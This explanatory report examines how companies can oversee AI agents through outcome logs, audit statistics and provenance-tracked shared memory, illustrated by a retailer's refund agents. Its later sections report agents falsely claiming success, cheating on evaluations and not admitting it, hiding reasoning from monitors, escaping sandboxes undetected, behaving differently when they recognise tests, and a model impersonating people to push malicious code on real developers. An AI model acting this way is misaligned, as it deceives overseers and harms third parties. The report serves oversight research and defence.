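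TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem* quotes the analyst Craig Durr, who points out that the company that defines success also bills the customer for it. It is unclear how often customers go silent even though the agent has failed. A respondent in the forum thread, whose team has about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited Fin's results and typically found only a handful of wrong labels. That is reassuring about Fin's answers, but another participant noted that a customer who is told a refund is on its way can leave happy whether or not the payment went through.

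A language model can also grade the result. Zendesk, another seller of customer-service software, waits 72 hours and then has a model read the conversation to check whether the agent solved the problem. Advani's results suggest that such a check adds little when the agent falsely claims to have acted. He gave five models the records of successful runs and of failures that the agents had presented as successes. He measured how often each model ranked a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, where guessing would score 50%. No model exceeded 65%, even with a full description of the task, because the agents' confident closing words misled them.

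A grader may do better if it can see the results of the agent's actions. In *RUIBench*, a fresh model that saw only the final camera images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the same pattern follows from Banerjee's argument.

A direct query to the bank or the order system is the best of these sources when one is available, but it only covers what someone thought to check. If a customer gets a refund by sending a photograph of somebody else's broken kettle, the retailer's systems will still show a correct payment to the right card. The checker can also contain errors. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of research tasks, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after researchers fixed the faults and gave it a less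 restrictive scaffold.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the retailer draws 3,000 refunds at random, labels every one correctly, and finds no harm. Some of the refunds it didn't sample may still be harmful. If a share *p* of all refunds is harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 refunds this is 0.1%, so the retailer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one refund in 1,000 is harmful.

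An audit that finds no harmful refunds in a sample of 3,000 supports an upper bound of 0.1% on the harmful rate. At 5,000 refunds a day, up to five a day could still be harmful. The shop in the earlier example, which misdirects one refund in 10,000, would pass such an audit about three times in four. The 0.1% bound also holds only if reviewers label every refund correctly. If they recognise only half of the harmful refunds, the same clean sample supports a bound of 0.2%.

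Noticing a change takes a different calculation. The retailer compares two periods, in which the true rates of harm are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and needs about this many labelled refunds in each:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, so the retailer accepts a one-in-20 chance of seeing a change in either direction when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. By this formula, the retailer needs about 2,300 refunds per period to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. The table covers rarer harm.

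| Rate of harm doubles | Labelled refunds needed per period | Time to collect them at 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | About 2,300 | Half a day |
| From 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 | Five days |
| From 0.01% to 0.02% | About 235,000 | 47 days |

The last column assumes that software labels every refund; people are much slower. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a study based on interviews with machine-learning engineers, mentions an organisation that hired freelancers to label about 20 items a day. At that pace, 2,300 labels would take almost four months.

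Outcome logs suit harms that are frequent and individually small. A retailer that sends 1% of refunds to the wrong card can measure the problem within days, fix it, confirm that the fix worked, and repay the few dozen customers affected each day. Outcome logs fail for a disaster that happens once in a million runs, such as an agent emptying the refund account overnight, because they record it only after the money is gone. The retailer would also need three million runs without such a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million. That would take 600 days, and the retailer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

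Logging near misses helps a little. If a spending limit blocks an unusually large payment, the retailer can log the attempt as an outcome and learn from it before a loss occurs. But this works only for dangers that someone has already thought to block. When harm is rare, the usefulness of an alert also depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms.

### Late, missing and biased labels

All these calculations assume that the retailer knows the ground truth, a trusted judgement of whether each run was correct or harmful. According to the research that Rao and colleagues reviewed, such labels are often late, expensive or impossible to get once a system is in use. An engineer in the 2024 interviews had no idea how well models performed on live data, because feedback was always at least two weeks behind.

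*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes several patterns of late or missing labels. Every label may arrive after the same delay, or the delay may vary randomly. Labels may exist only for some decisions, as when a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans. Reviewers may also label a random share of cases because they lack time to label them all.

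A fixed delay is easy to allow for, and labels for a random share of cases are still representative. The loan pattern is harder to handle, and it also occurs at the retailer. When the policy agent wrongly refuses a refund, there is no payment that could later go wrong, and the customer may shop elsewhere. If the bank based its decisions only on information it recorded, it can sometimes estimate the missing results from similar cases.

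Complaints don't allow even that, because whether a result gets labelled depends on the result itself and on whom it affected. Ms Khan will not complain about £35 that she had no right to. A customer who speaks little English may give up on a missing £60, and another may not know that a complaints form exists. A fall in complaints alone doesn't show whether the agents have improved or the retailer has hidden the form.

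Defenders of outcome logs can answer with random audits, in which a reviewer checks a sample of refunds whether or not anyone complained. Suppose an audit of 3,000 refunds finds 30 harmful ones, and customers had complained about six of them. The retailer can then multiply its daily complaints by five to estimate the daily number of harmful refunds. With only 30 cases the estimate is rough, and the right multiplier could be anywhere from about three to ten. The audit also has to include refused refunds, or it will miss customers who were wrongly denied money.

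To test the log, the retailer invents customers with cracked kettles and cancelled cards, for whom it knows the right treatment, and mixes them in with the real ones. If the agents mishandle 100 of these cases and reviewers label only 60 as harmful, the reviewers are missing about 40% of such errors, and the retailer can correct its other estimates. Agents may behave differently if they recognise an invented customer, as OpenAI's models did in safety tests. To test only the reviewers, the retailer can avoid this problem by writing faulty refunds directly into the records.

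People outside the conversation need a separate follow-up. When the triage agent filed another customer's legal threat under Ms Khan's name, the complaint disappeared from that customer's file, and a log organised by refund would never connect the two. The retailer would have to list every person whose records an agent changed, then ask a random sample of them whether anything had gone wrong. This is slow and somewhat intrusive, but these people may not know that an agent was involved.

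Some harms are too small for anyone to notice in a single case. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how incident reports could capture damage spread across thousands of people. If a retailer's agents offered slightly smaller partial refunds to customers who write in poor English, each offer might fall within policy and each customer might accept it. A log of results has an advantage over complaints and individual traces here, because the retailer can use it to compare average refunds between groups. But the retailer would have to record which group each customer belongs to, and many customers would not want that.

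## The case for shared agent memory as an oversight record

The retailer might learn from an outcome log that refunds have been going wrong since March, and from the traces of those refunds that the payment agent read the same note each time. But if the policy agent wrote that note in February and the retailer keeps full traces for only a week, nobody can tell from either record where the note came from. Advocates of shared memory want to close this gap by attaching a record of origin to each stored item. Agents keep an item for as long as it is useful, so this record will usually outlast the trace of the run that produced the item. An investigator can then work backward from a harmful payment to where the false belief began, and forward to the other actions it affected.

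*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) calls a memory heritable if agents can reload it, it changes what they do, and it can reach other agents or later versions of the system. Such a memory can alter a whole team's behaviour while the underlying models stay the same, so testing the models before release would not reveal the change. In the system the paper describes, an automatically written memory file contained three false entries that were plausible enough to survive until a later audit. Nobody counted the file's total entries, so the error rate is unknown.

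They propose treating shared memory as an institution's records. Each item should show who drafted it, the evidence for it, and who approved it. A correction should link to the item it replaces and leave the old text in place, and rejected drafts should stay on file. If the retailer overwrote "refund to card ending 1182" with the customer's new card, it would erase the best explanation of why the kettle refund failed.

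Cuadros and colleagues make only modest claims for such rules. After they introduced theirs, an agent still made up an analysis of a source it had not read, but the incident went on record and led to a new rule that agents should abstain when they lack evidence. This evidence comes from a single system with 12 recorded events, with no comparison to a system run differently.

### A model of governed memory

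*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a shared-memory system as *F = (A, M, G, P, T)*. *A* is the set of agents, *M* the memory they share, *G* the rules about who may do what, *P* the provenance data, and *T* the rules for ordering items in time and deciding which items replace others.

Each write to memory is a record *w = (a, c, s, t, p)*. For the note about card 1182, *a* is the triage agent, *c* is the text, *s* is the scope (the agents that may see it), *t* is its place in time, and *p* identifies the conversation it came from. Retrieval in this model depends on how close an item is in meaning to the query, as in ordinary memory software, but also on which agent sent the query, what the rules allow, and which items are still current.

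The central rule is that no agent retrieves an item outside its scope. If an agent *a* makes a retrieval *r*, then

*w* ∈ *r* ⇒ auth(*a*, *s*, *G*),

which means that *r* may contain the item *w* only if the rules *G* entitle the agent to see items of scope *s*. Scopes are nested, from a single agent to a team to a whole customer account. The rule protects privacy, but it also helps an investigator. If the system enforces it everywhere, a false note with team scope cannot have reached agents outside that team through memory, and the investigator can leave them out.

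Margalit and colleagues identify four ways in which shared memory fails. At the retailer they might look like this:

- Unauthorised leakage: the triage agent retrieves bank details meant only for the payment agent.
- Stale propagation: one agent records that card 1182 has been cancelled, but the payment agent goes on retrieving the old number.
- Contradiction persistence: "the approval limit is £50" and "the approval limit is £500" both remain available, and an agent may find either.
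- Provenance collapse: nobody can establish who wrote the note about Ms Khan's legal threat, or from what.

### What a live test found

Margalit and colleagues tested these properties on MemClaw, a commercial memory service, on 30 May 2026. They used ArgusFleet, an open-source program that writes items through MemClaw's normal interface and then checks what different agents can retrieve.

The provenance test gave the best result. ArgusFleet wrote 50 chains, each describing an invented incident in four items: an observation, a hypothesis, a remedy and a check that the remedy had worked. Starting from the last item, it rebuilt all 50 chains and identified the right writer at every step, typically in about 1.2 seconds per chain. But ArgusFleet had supplied the link to the parent item with each write, so the test shows that MemClaw preserves the links it receives, not whether working agents would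 supply them. The test also had to stay within MemClaw's limit of ten writes per second from each customer. Earlier runs that exceeded this limit lost parts of some chains.

MemClaw gives each agent a trust level, and an agent at level 1 should read only its own team's items. But when a level 1 agent requested another team's item by its identifier, it got the item, because the code checked only that the agent belonged to the right customer account. The developers fixed the fault the next day, and in a retest all 36 such requests failed. The retest did not cover searches, although 72 of the 164 searches that should have found nothing had returned an item outside the searching agent's scope.

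The remaining problem is that MemClaw can reject a correction as a near-duplicate. ArgusFleet wrote 200 pairs of contradictory facts to it, such as two different regions for the same service. MemClaw accepted both facts in 90 pairs, and each time it marked the older one as outdated and linked the newer one to it. In the other 110 pairs, its near-duplicate filter rejected at least one fact before it checked for contradictions. The filter rejected 206 of the 400 writes in total. Some of these rejections were due to the test's repetitive wording, but Margalit and colleagues couldn't say how many.

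Their explanation of the fault is convincing, however, because contradictions often look like duplicates. "The approval limit is £50" differs from "the approval limit is £500" by one character. If the retailer's staff tried to correct the false figure, the filter could reject the correction and leave the old figure in use. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions first whenever the fact being written is in a structured form.

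MemClaw's makers ran this test themselves, on a single customer account, and didn't compare it with any other memory system. They published the unflattering results and the event records behind most of the figures, so the work is more credible than a typical vendor's evaluation. One exception is the scope gap, which nobody can reproduce now that the service has changed. The evidence for it is a dated observation and a reading of the code.

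### A mesh in which each agent keeps its own version

MemClaw keeps one store for all agents, while in the Mesh Memory Protocol each agent has its own. Agents using the protocol exchange blocks with seven fixed fields: focus, issue, intent, motivation, commitment, perspective and mood. The field names are the same for every kind of work, so any two agents can compare blocks without first agreeing on a format.

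To judge a field, the receiving agent's software represents its meaning as a vector, a list of numbers, and compares this with a weighted average *v̂*ᶠ of what the agent has already stored in that field. The distance is

*δ*ᶠ = 1 − cos(*v̂*ᶠ, *v*ᶠ),

where *v*ᶠ is the incoming vector. The software then averages the seven distances, with weights that depend on the agent's role. An agent that checks compliance, for instance, gives more weight to commitment and focus. By default, a block counts as redundant if every distance is below 0.10. Otherwise the software accepts it outright if the average is at most 0.25, accepts it with caution up to 0.50, and rejects it above that.

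When an agent accepts a block, it stores a version containing the original's key, which the software computes from the original's content. Blocks never change once an agent has sent them, so every revision creates a new block that links to its parent. An agent can also use these links to recognise when a claim that seems to come from another agent is a reworked version of its own.

These separate versions help an auditor find misunderstandings between agents. Suppose the policy agent sends "refunds up to £500 are automatic for trade customers" and the payment agent stores "refunds up to £500 are automatic". With both versions and a link between them, the auditor can see that the payment agent left out "for trade customers". A common store would contain only the sender's correct text, so the auditor would have to infer the misunderstanding from later payments.

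But the payment agent's store alone does not show what the agent was told, so the auditor also needs the sender's copy. Under Xu's retention rule, blocks expire once they have no live descendants, and a payment does not count as a descendant. If the payment agent acts on a block but never builds another from it, the sender's copy can expire even though the money has moved.

The record also omits rejected blocks, because the software drops them before the agent sees them. If a colleague warned the payment agent that the £500 limit was wrong and the software rejected the warning, the agent's memory would contain no sign of it. The software might class the warning as redundant because it differs so little from the false belief. Corrections are also hard, because staff cannot fix one central item. They must send a new block to every agent that holds a version, and each agent may reject it.

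The links also need checking. In the one received block that Xu prints in full, the parent link points to the block itself because of a software fault that Xu has since fixed. The blocks are also unsigned, so proof of who wrote a block depends on the connection that delivered it.

Xu designed the protocol for collaboration. Its main reported use is at Xu's one-person company, where Claude sessions with different roles run daily operations. In one project, three sessions produced training data under rules fixed in advance. One session proposed a different validation method and the quality reviewer agreed, but the compliance session called a halt and cited the rules. The reviewer then reread them and changed its position without human involvement.

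This episode shows that agents on a mesh can stop one another and leave a linked record of the disagreement. It is weak evidence about safety because all three sessions used the same model, none was trying to mislead the others, and nobody ran a comparison without the protocol. Xu also found no clear case in which the field-by-field check itself caught a problem. The compliance session might have raised the same objection in an ordinary group chat.

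### Checking an item's history before acting on it

A company can also use provenance to prevent harm, by having software check an item's history before an agent reads it or acts on it. Three designs do this. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) focuses on who may read what, *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) focuses on which actions an item may justify, and *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two.

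| | Collaborative Memory | MemLineage | MAP-Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rule | The user must have access to every agent that contributed to the item, and the agent to every resource used | Items need a valid signature; no limits by reader | The agent must be on the item's list of permitted readers |
| Lineage | Time, user, agents and resources, but no parent items | Signed items in a log that nobody can quietly rewrite, with weighted links to parents | A graph of sources, items, claims and actions |
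| Check before action | None | Refuses sensitive actions that rest on untrusted sources, or asks the user | Demands more trustworthy support for riskier actions |
| Main result | Up to 61% fewer calls to outside resources | Stopped all three simulated attacks; signatures alone stopped one | Unsafe actions in 1.5% of 2,700 simulated tasks, against 20.8% for the best alternative |

Collaborative Memory splits storage into private and shared tiers, and its access rule uses today's permissions. If *A*(*m*) is the set of agents that helped create item *m*, and *R*(*m*) the set of resources they used, then a user *u* working through agent *a* at time *t* can reach

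*M*(*u*, *a*, *t*) = {*m* : *A*(*m*) ⊆ *A*(*u*, *t*) and *R*(*m*) ⊆ *R*(*a*, *t*)}.

Here *A*(*u*, *t*) is the set of agents that user *u* may call at time *t*, and *R*(*a*, *t*) is the set of resources that agent *a* may use at that time. If the retailer withdraws an agent's access to the complaints database, the agent also loses access to every memory item that drew on that database. The 61% saving is a gain in efficiency and came from simulated users with overlapping questions. The provenance data omit parent items, so an investigator could find the database behind an item but not the chain of notes between the two.

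In MAP-Graph, a new item can be read only by those allowed to read all its sources. The software removes items that the agent may not read and ranks the rest by relevance multiplied by a trust score. It multiplies an item's trust score by 0.25 if the item descends from any untrusted source. Before an action, the software checks the supporting items again. Answering a question requires a trust score of at least 0.30, while a high-risk action requires at least 0.85 and must not rely on any item with a tainted ancestor.

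A company that looked only at results could miss agents reading private items. When Wang, Yan and colleagues switched off the permission filter in an experiment on MAP-Graph, the success rate rose from 95.0% to 96.0%, but every attempted unauthorised read then succeeded, whereas none had before. The later check still blocked most forbidden actions, so the final results looked better despite these reads.

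MemLineage has some evidence from live models. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none with MemLineage. The software can also repair an action instead of refusing it. In six simulated banking tasks, refusing actions stopped every attack but left two of the legitimate tasks unfinished. When the software instead replaced the attacker's payee and amount with values from a trusted bill, only one remained unfinished.

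The figures for MemLineage and MAP-Graph come mostly from small or scripted tests in which the designers had labelled the untrusted sources in advance. Labelling sources suits prompt injection, where the malicious text comes from outside. It helps less with an agent's own mistakes, because an agent that misreads one of the retailer's own documents produces a false item that traces back to a trusted source.

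### Following a false refund limit in both directions

Suppose the retailer's agents look up the approval limit in shared memory. The true limit is £50, but over two weeks they store these items:

| Date | Stored text | Writer | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | "Trade customers: refunds up to £500 need no approval" | Triage agent | A trade contract in the retailer's files |
| 9 March | "Refunds up to £500 need no approval" | Policy agent | The item of 2 March |
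| 16 March | "Checklist: damaged goods qualify; get approval above £500" | Policy agent | The item of 9 March and the returns policy |

From 16 March, the payment agent reads the checklist before every refund. On 13 April, an accountant asks why nobody approved £320 for a coffee machine.

The investigator starts from that payment and works backward. The payment agent had read the checklist, which came from the 9 March item, which came from the 2 March item, which came from the contract. Comparing each text with its source shows where the error began. The contract and the 2 March item are correct, but the 9 March item leaves out the words "trade customers". The retailer therefore needs to change how the policy agent condenses rules.

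The investigator then works forward from the item of 9 March. It led to the checklist, which was used for every refund in the following four weeks, about 140,000 at 5,000 a day. Most were for less than £50, so the false limit didn't affect them. Suppose that 6,000 were between £50 and £500, went to ordinary customers and had no approval. These are the affected payments, but staff still have to review them because they would have approved many of them anyway.

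Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, automate the forward search and the repair that follows. Their software starts from an item that someone has identified as false. It follows recorded links to later claims, actions and items, keeps whatever has independent support, and reruns the steps that the final answer depends on. In 150 constructed cases from shopping, travel and customer support, it answered 85.3% correctly, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair.

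The repairs often didn't last. When the researchers repeated the user's last request with the repaired memory, the error returned in 26.6% of the cases the software had fixed and 12.1% of those the language model had fixed. For outdated items, like the note about card 1182, it returned in 78.1% of cases. Rerunning nearly all the steps cut the overall rate to 7.1% but needed about four times as many model calls.

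The test for independent support may be too lenient, because one sound source is enough to save a derived item even if it supports only part of the text. The retailer's checklist also draws on the genuine returns policy, so it would pass the test and keep its £500 limit. In the experiment, the software examined 143 derived items, of which 141 passed the test, and withdrew none. The retailer should therefore have a person read every item derived from a false one. Staff would also have to recover any money themselves, because even a perfect repair would correct only the agents' records.

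### What memory leaves out

Memory contains only what agents store. If the payment agent splits a refund to avoid approval, it need not store a note about it, and an auditor who reads only the shared memory would miss the split. Even the search for the 6,000 payments depends on another record, a log of which items the payment agent read before each refund. MAP-Graph keeps such a log, but the MemClaw test followed only links between items. The simplest solution for the retailer is to store the identifiers of the items the agent read in each payment's trace, and keep them after deleting the full content.

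Influence can also pass from one item to another without leaving a usable link. MemLineage estimates how strongly each parent *p* shaped a new item *c*, as a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1, and ignores weights at or below a threshold *τ*. It rates items from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new item takes the worst rating among the parents that count:

trust(*c*) = max of trust(*p*) over all parents with *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*.

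If no parent exceeds the threshold, the software treats the item as trusted. Suppose an outside document shapes a summary with weight 0.9, that summary feeds into another, and so on, with each link having 0.7 times the weight of the one before. The fifth link has a weight of about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary would lose the warning label, although the outside document may still be shaping what the agents do.

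A company can avoid this by counting every item that an agent retrieved as a full parent, but then harmless items also get warning labels, and a forward search returns far more than anyone can review. Some parents may still be missing because, by default, MemLineage draws parents only from the results of the latest retrieval before a write. If the policy agent looked up the trade contract first and the returns policy second, MemLineage would link the checklist only to the returns policy unless a developer had declared the contract as a source too.

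Agents can also influence each other without using memory. The triage agent might mention the £500 limit in a message to the payment agent, which acts on it immediately. An investigator would have to find that message in the trace of the run, if the retailer still had the trace.

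## The case that telemetry will miss serious harm

A retailer can close many gaps in its records by keeping traces for longer, auditing refunds at random and storing the source of every note. Sceptics doubt that this will be enough. They argue that records reveal harm only because of how today's models happen to work, which the retailer does not control. Their argument has four steps:

1. Monitors can find harm because today's agents write out much of their reasoning, take actions that people can recognise as wrong, and send each other messages in plain language.
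2. Nobody can guarantee that later agents will do the same, and some already do it less.
3. Few companies measure these properties regularly, so a monitor could lose its value without anyone noticing.
4. Companies tend to give more capable agents more access, so the agents that are hardest to monitor may also be able to do the most damage.

### Four surfaces that oversight rests on

AISI published the fullest version of this case in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature, and added their own analysis of how oversight could fail. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, names four "oversight surfaces", the parts of a system that monitors and investigators can examine.

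| Surface | What it offers today | How it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations: the numbers a model computes as it works | Simple detectors, which some products already use | Further training may change how the model represents a concept |
| Chain of thought: the reasoning a model writes as it works on a task | Plans and motives in readable text | The model may reason internally instead, or control what it writes |
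| External actions | Tool calls and their effects | Harmful actions may look like ordinary work |
| Communication between agents | Messages and stored notes in plain text | Agents may store memories as lists of numbers that people cannot read |

The last row undermines the case for shared memory. An investigator could trace the retailer's false £500 limit because the words "trade customers" appeared in one note and were missing from the next. If the agents had stored both notes as numbers, the links between them would have survived, but nobody could have compared the wording.

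Taylor and colleagues identify more than 20 ways oversight could degrade, and they rate the likelihood and severity of the main ones by judgement rather than measurement. A "likely" rating means a 55% to 75% chance that the problem becomes as severe as stated before AI fully automates AI research.

The May report is less pessimistic about the present, finding that existing techniques largely work for today's systems, although newer methods are not mature enough to replace them. Jordan Taylor, the report's first author, gives a personal view on the forum LessWrong that overseers can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave, but that problems a model is unaware of are much harder to catch. The kettle refund is a small example of such a problem, because the payment agent did not know that the card was cancelled, and its reasoning would have looked innocent.

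### Less to read in the reasoning

Sceptics worry most about written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere recommended monitoring it alongside other methods, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning might be fragile.

A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model has to write to solve a problem, as most people need paper for long division. It is less informative if the model can solve hard problems without writing, or can choose what to leave out. Researchers have measured both abilities.

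In March 2026, Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* described a study by OpenAI and several universities that tested how well models control their reasoning. The researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions on how to reason, such as avoiding a certain word. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, which was reassuring at the time of the study.

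AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes its December findings on models awaiting release, including how well they could solve problems without written working and leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. They did this when explicitly instructed to, and AISI has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

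Some of the causes seem hard to avoid. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing as their initial training makes them better at predicting text, which is the purpose of that training. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well monitors work, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

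*Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra makes slight use of recurrent depth, a design in which a model repeats some of its internal computation before it writes the next word. OpenAI believes this design has so far done minimal damage to monitorability. But OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning is markedly harder to monitor than before, so if it is right about the design, most of the decline must have another cause.

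Agents' traces already have gaps. In July 2026 AISI published tests in which five leading models each attempted tasks 475 times, and all five sometimes cheated by breaking a rule or taking a forbidden shortcut. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), some models wrote almost no reasoning for the step where they cheated. When asked afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI does not think they were trying to deceive. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI attributes the differences in cheating mainly to training.

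The mathematics result probably matters more for elaborate schemes than for the retailer. A payment agent needs very little reasoning to split a £60 refund to avoid approval, and older models could presumably have done it without writing any of it down. For harm that simple, the reasoning was informative only because models usually wrote it down even when they didn't need to.

### Whether watching actions is enough

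If reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on actions. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether that would be enough to prevent harm. The argument that it would be is that an agent can do little damage without acting. The payment agent, for example, cannot send money without calling the payment service. Software can also go beyond raising alerts by using "control protocols" to block a suspicious action, reverse it, or make the model try again.

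The opposing argument is that some harmful actions look like normal work. Taylor and colleagues describe monitoring only actions as a minimum safeguard, which works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating but is not enough by itself. Developers can release a model whose motives remain uncertain if they think monitoring and control will prevent harm. Otherwise, they need much stronger evidence before release that the model has the aims they intended.

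In a December experiment, AISI told models to try to leave a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. It gave a monitor the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model in the study, which AISI identifies only by the codename DERWENT, did so in 32%.

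The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the experiment measured what the model could do when told to, not what it would do unprompted at work. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This supports the more optimistic experts on harm that takes many unusual steps, but it gives little reason to expect monitors to catch harm that takes a few ordinary ones.

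### Judging real use from tests

Developers could rely less on monitoring if they could trust pre-release tests. But in 96% of runs of one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 such tests and finds no harm. By the rule of three, the developer could normally conclude with 95% confidence that the model causes harm in fewer than 0.3% of runs. But if the model behaved well in 960 of the runs only because it suspected a test, only the other 40 show how it acts when it suspects nothing. With 40 harmless runs, the developer can conclude only that the rate is below about 7%. The 7% figure is the worst case, since a model may suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway.

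cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates these possibilities. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test, while evaluation invariance means that it behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in one. A model with perfect invariance could notice every test and its results would still be valid. Anthropic examined the internal activations of Mythos 5.2 and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how those choices changed, or by how much.

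Models may behave better or worse in real use than in tests. OpenAI's six models misbehaved more often in a test than in similar real sessions, so a developer cannot assume that real behaviour will be somewhat worse than test results. The same uncertainty divides AISI and Anthropic. Both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they examined after a security exercise in July, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the evaluation.

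Agents can react to being monitored, even in real sessions that lack the artificial setting of a test. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote during a test that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Developers who monitor live reasoning because they distrust tests may therefore have less reasoning to examine.

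### Losses that nobody notices

Suppose the retailer's monitor raises 20 alerts a week until the vendor replaces the model in June, and five a week afterwards. The drop could mean that the new model behaves better or that the monitor is missing more of its misbehaviour, and the alert count alone can't show which. AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed in this way because companies do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

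Outsiders have even less information. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), which examines how AI companies check records of the agents they use internally, found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about such checks. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag invented attacks, but not how many of those cases reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything its employees had flagged independently, but if employees notice only obvious cases, this is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle ones.

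People may also watch agents less closely over time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for assuming, without demonstrating it, that oversight of AI would be at least as effective as oversight of employees. It predicts that agents will produce more work than people can review, and that companies will relax permission checks for speed as their trust grows. After six quiet months, the retailer might raise its approval threshold from £50 to £200, although the months might have been quiet because the monitor was failing. Agents might even help to write the monitoring software.

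### Facts outside the log

A monitor can also read every step correctly and still misjudge it, because whether an action is harmful can depend on facts that the log does not contain. If an agent sends 2,000 customers' addresses to an outside firm, it may be arranging deliveries or leaking private data, and telling which might require seeing a contract that is not in the log.

This problem was serious in AISI's July 2026 exercise, in which agents with deliberately granted internet access had to retrieve protected data from simulated company networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent mistook two unconnected software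 developers for targets, invented identities and pressed for malicious code to be accepted.

If the developers had been fictional characters on a simulated network, similar actions might have been part of the assignment. A monitor could read the agent's reasoning but could not tell from it whether the actions were part of the assignment, because the agent judged that the website was probably real and still treated the developers as part of the exercise. The monitor also needed a list of permitted targets.

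Companies can add such facts to their records if someone foresees which ones will matter. Even then, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that warning signals may emerge only in aggregate or be spread across parts of a system. The retailer's trace, bank statement and complaints database could each look normal, even though together they show that one customer's money keeps going to someone else. This weakness already affects simple agents and, unlike the loss of readable reasoning, does not depend on future models.

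### What imperfect records are still good for

Defenders of monitoring can point to the same exercise. A security monitor flagged an unusual network connection, and AISI stopped the runs and isolated the affected machines within about an hour of the alert. Detection did not require information about the agent's motives or the developers' identities. Because AISI had kept its old transcripts, it could search about 40,000 of them for similar behaviour. It found no resulting harm outside the exercise, though this was partly because the developer had refused the code.

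A record can also be useful without being complete. *Monitoring Monitorability*, published by OpenAI in 2025, argues that written reasoning doesn't have to faithfully describe everything a model computes, as long as it helps a monitor identify harmful actions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that AI systems leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than the equivalent human work. Few retailers, for example, have a step-by-step record of how an employee decided on a refund. The paper also says that continuous monitoring is feasible for agents but neither practical nor socially acceptable for people.

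Monitoring also does not have to be the only safeguard. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) examines auditing after the event, monitoring during the work, and "steering", which means setting an agent's task and permissions before it starts. It finds that all three are necessary and that each has limits. For example, a £500 daily limit on what the payment agent can send still applies when monitoring detects nothing.

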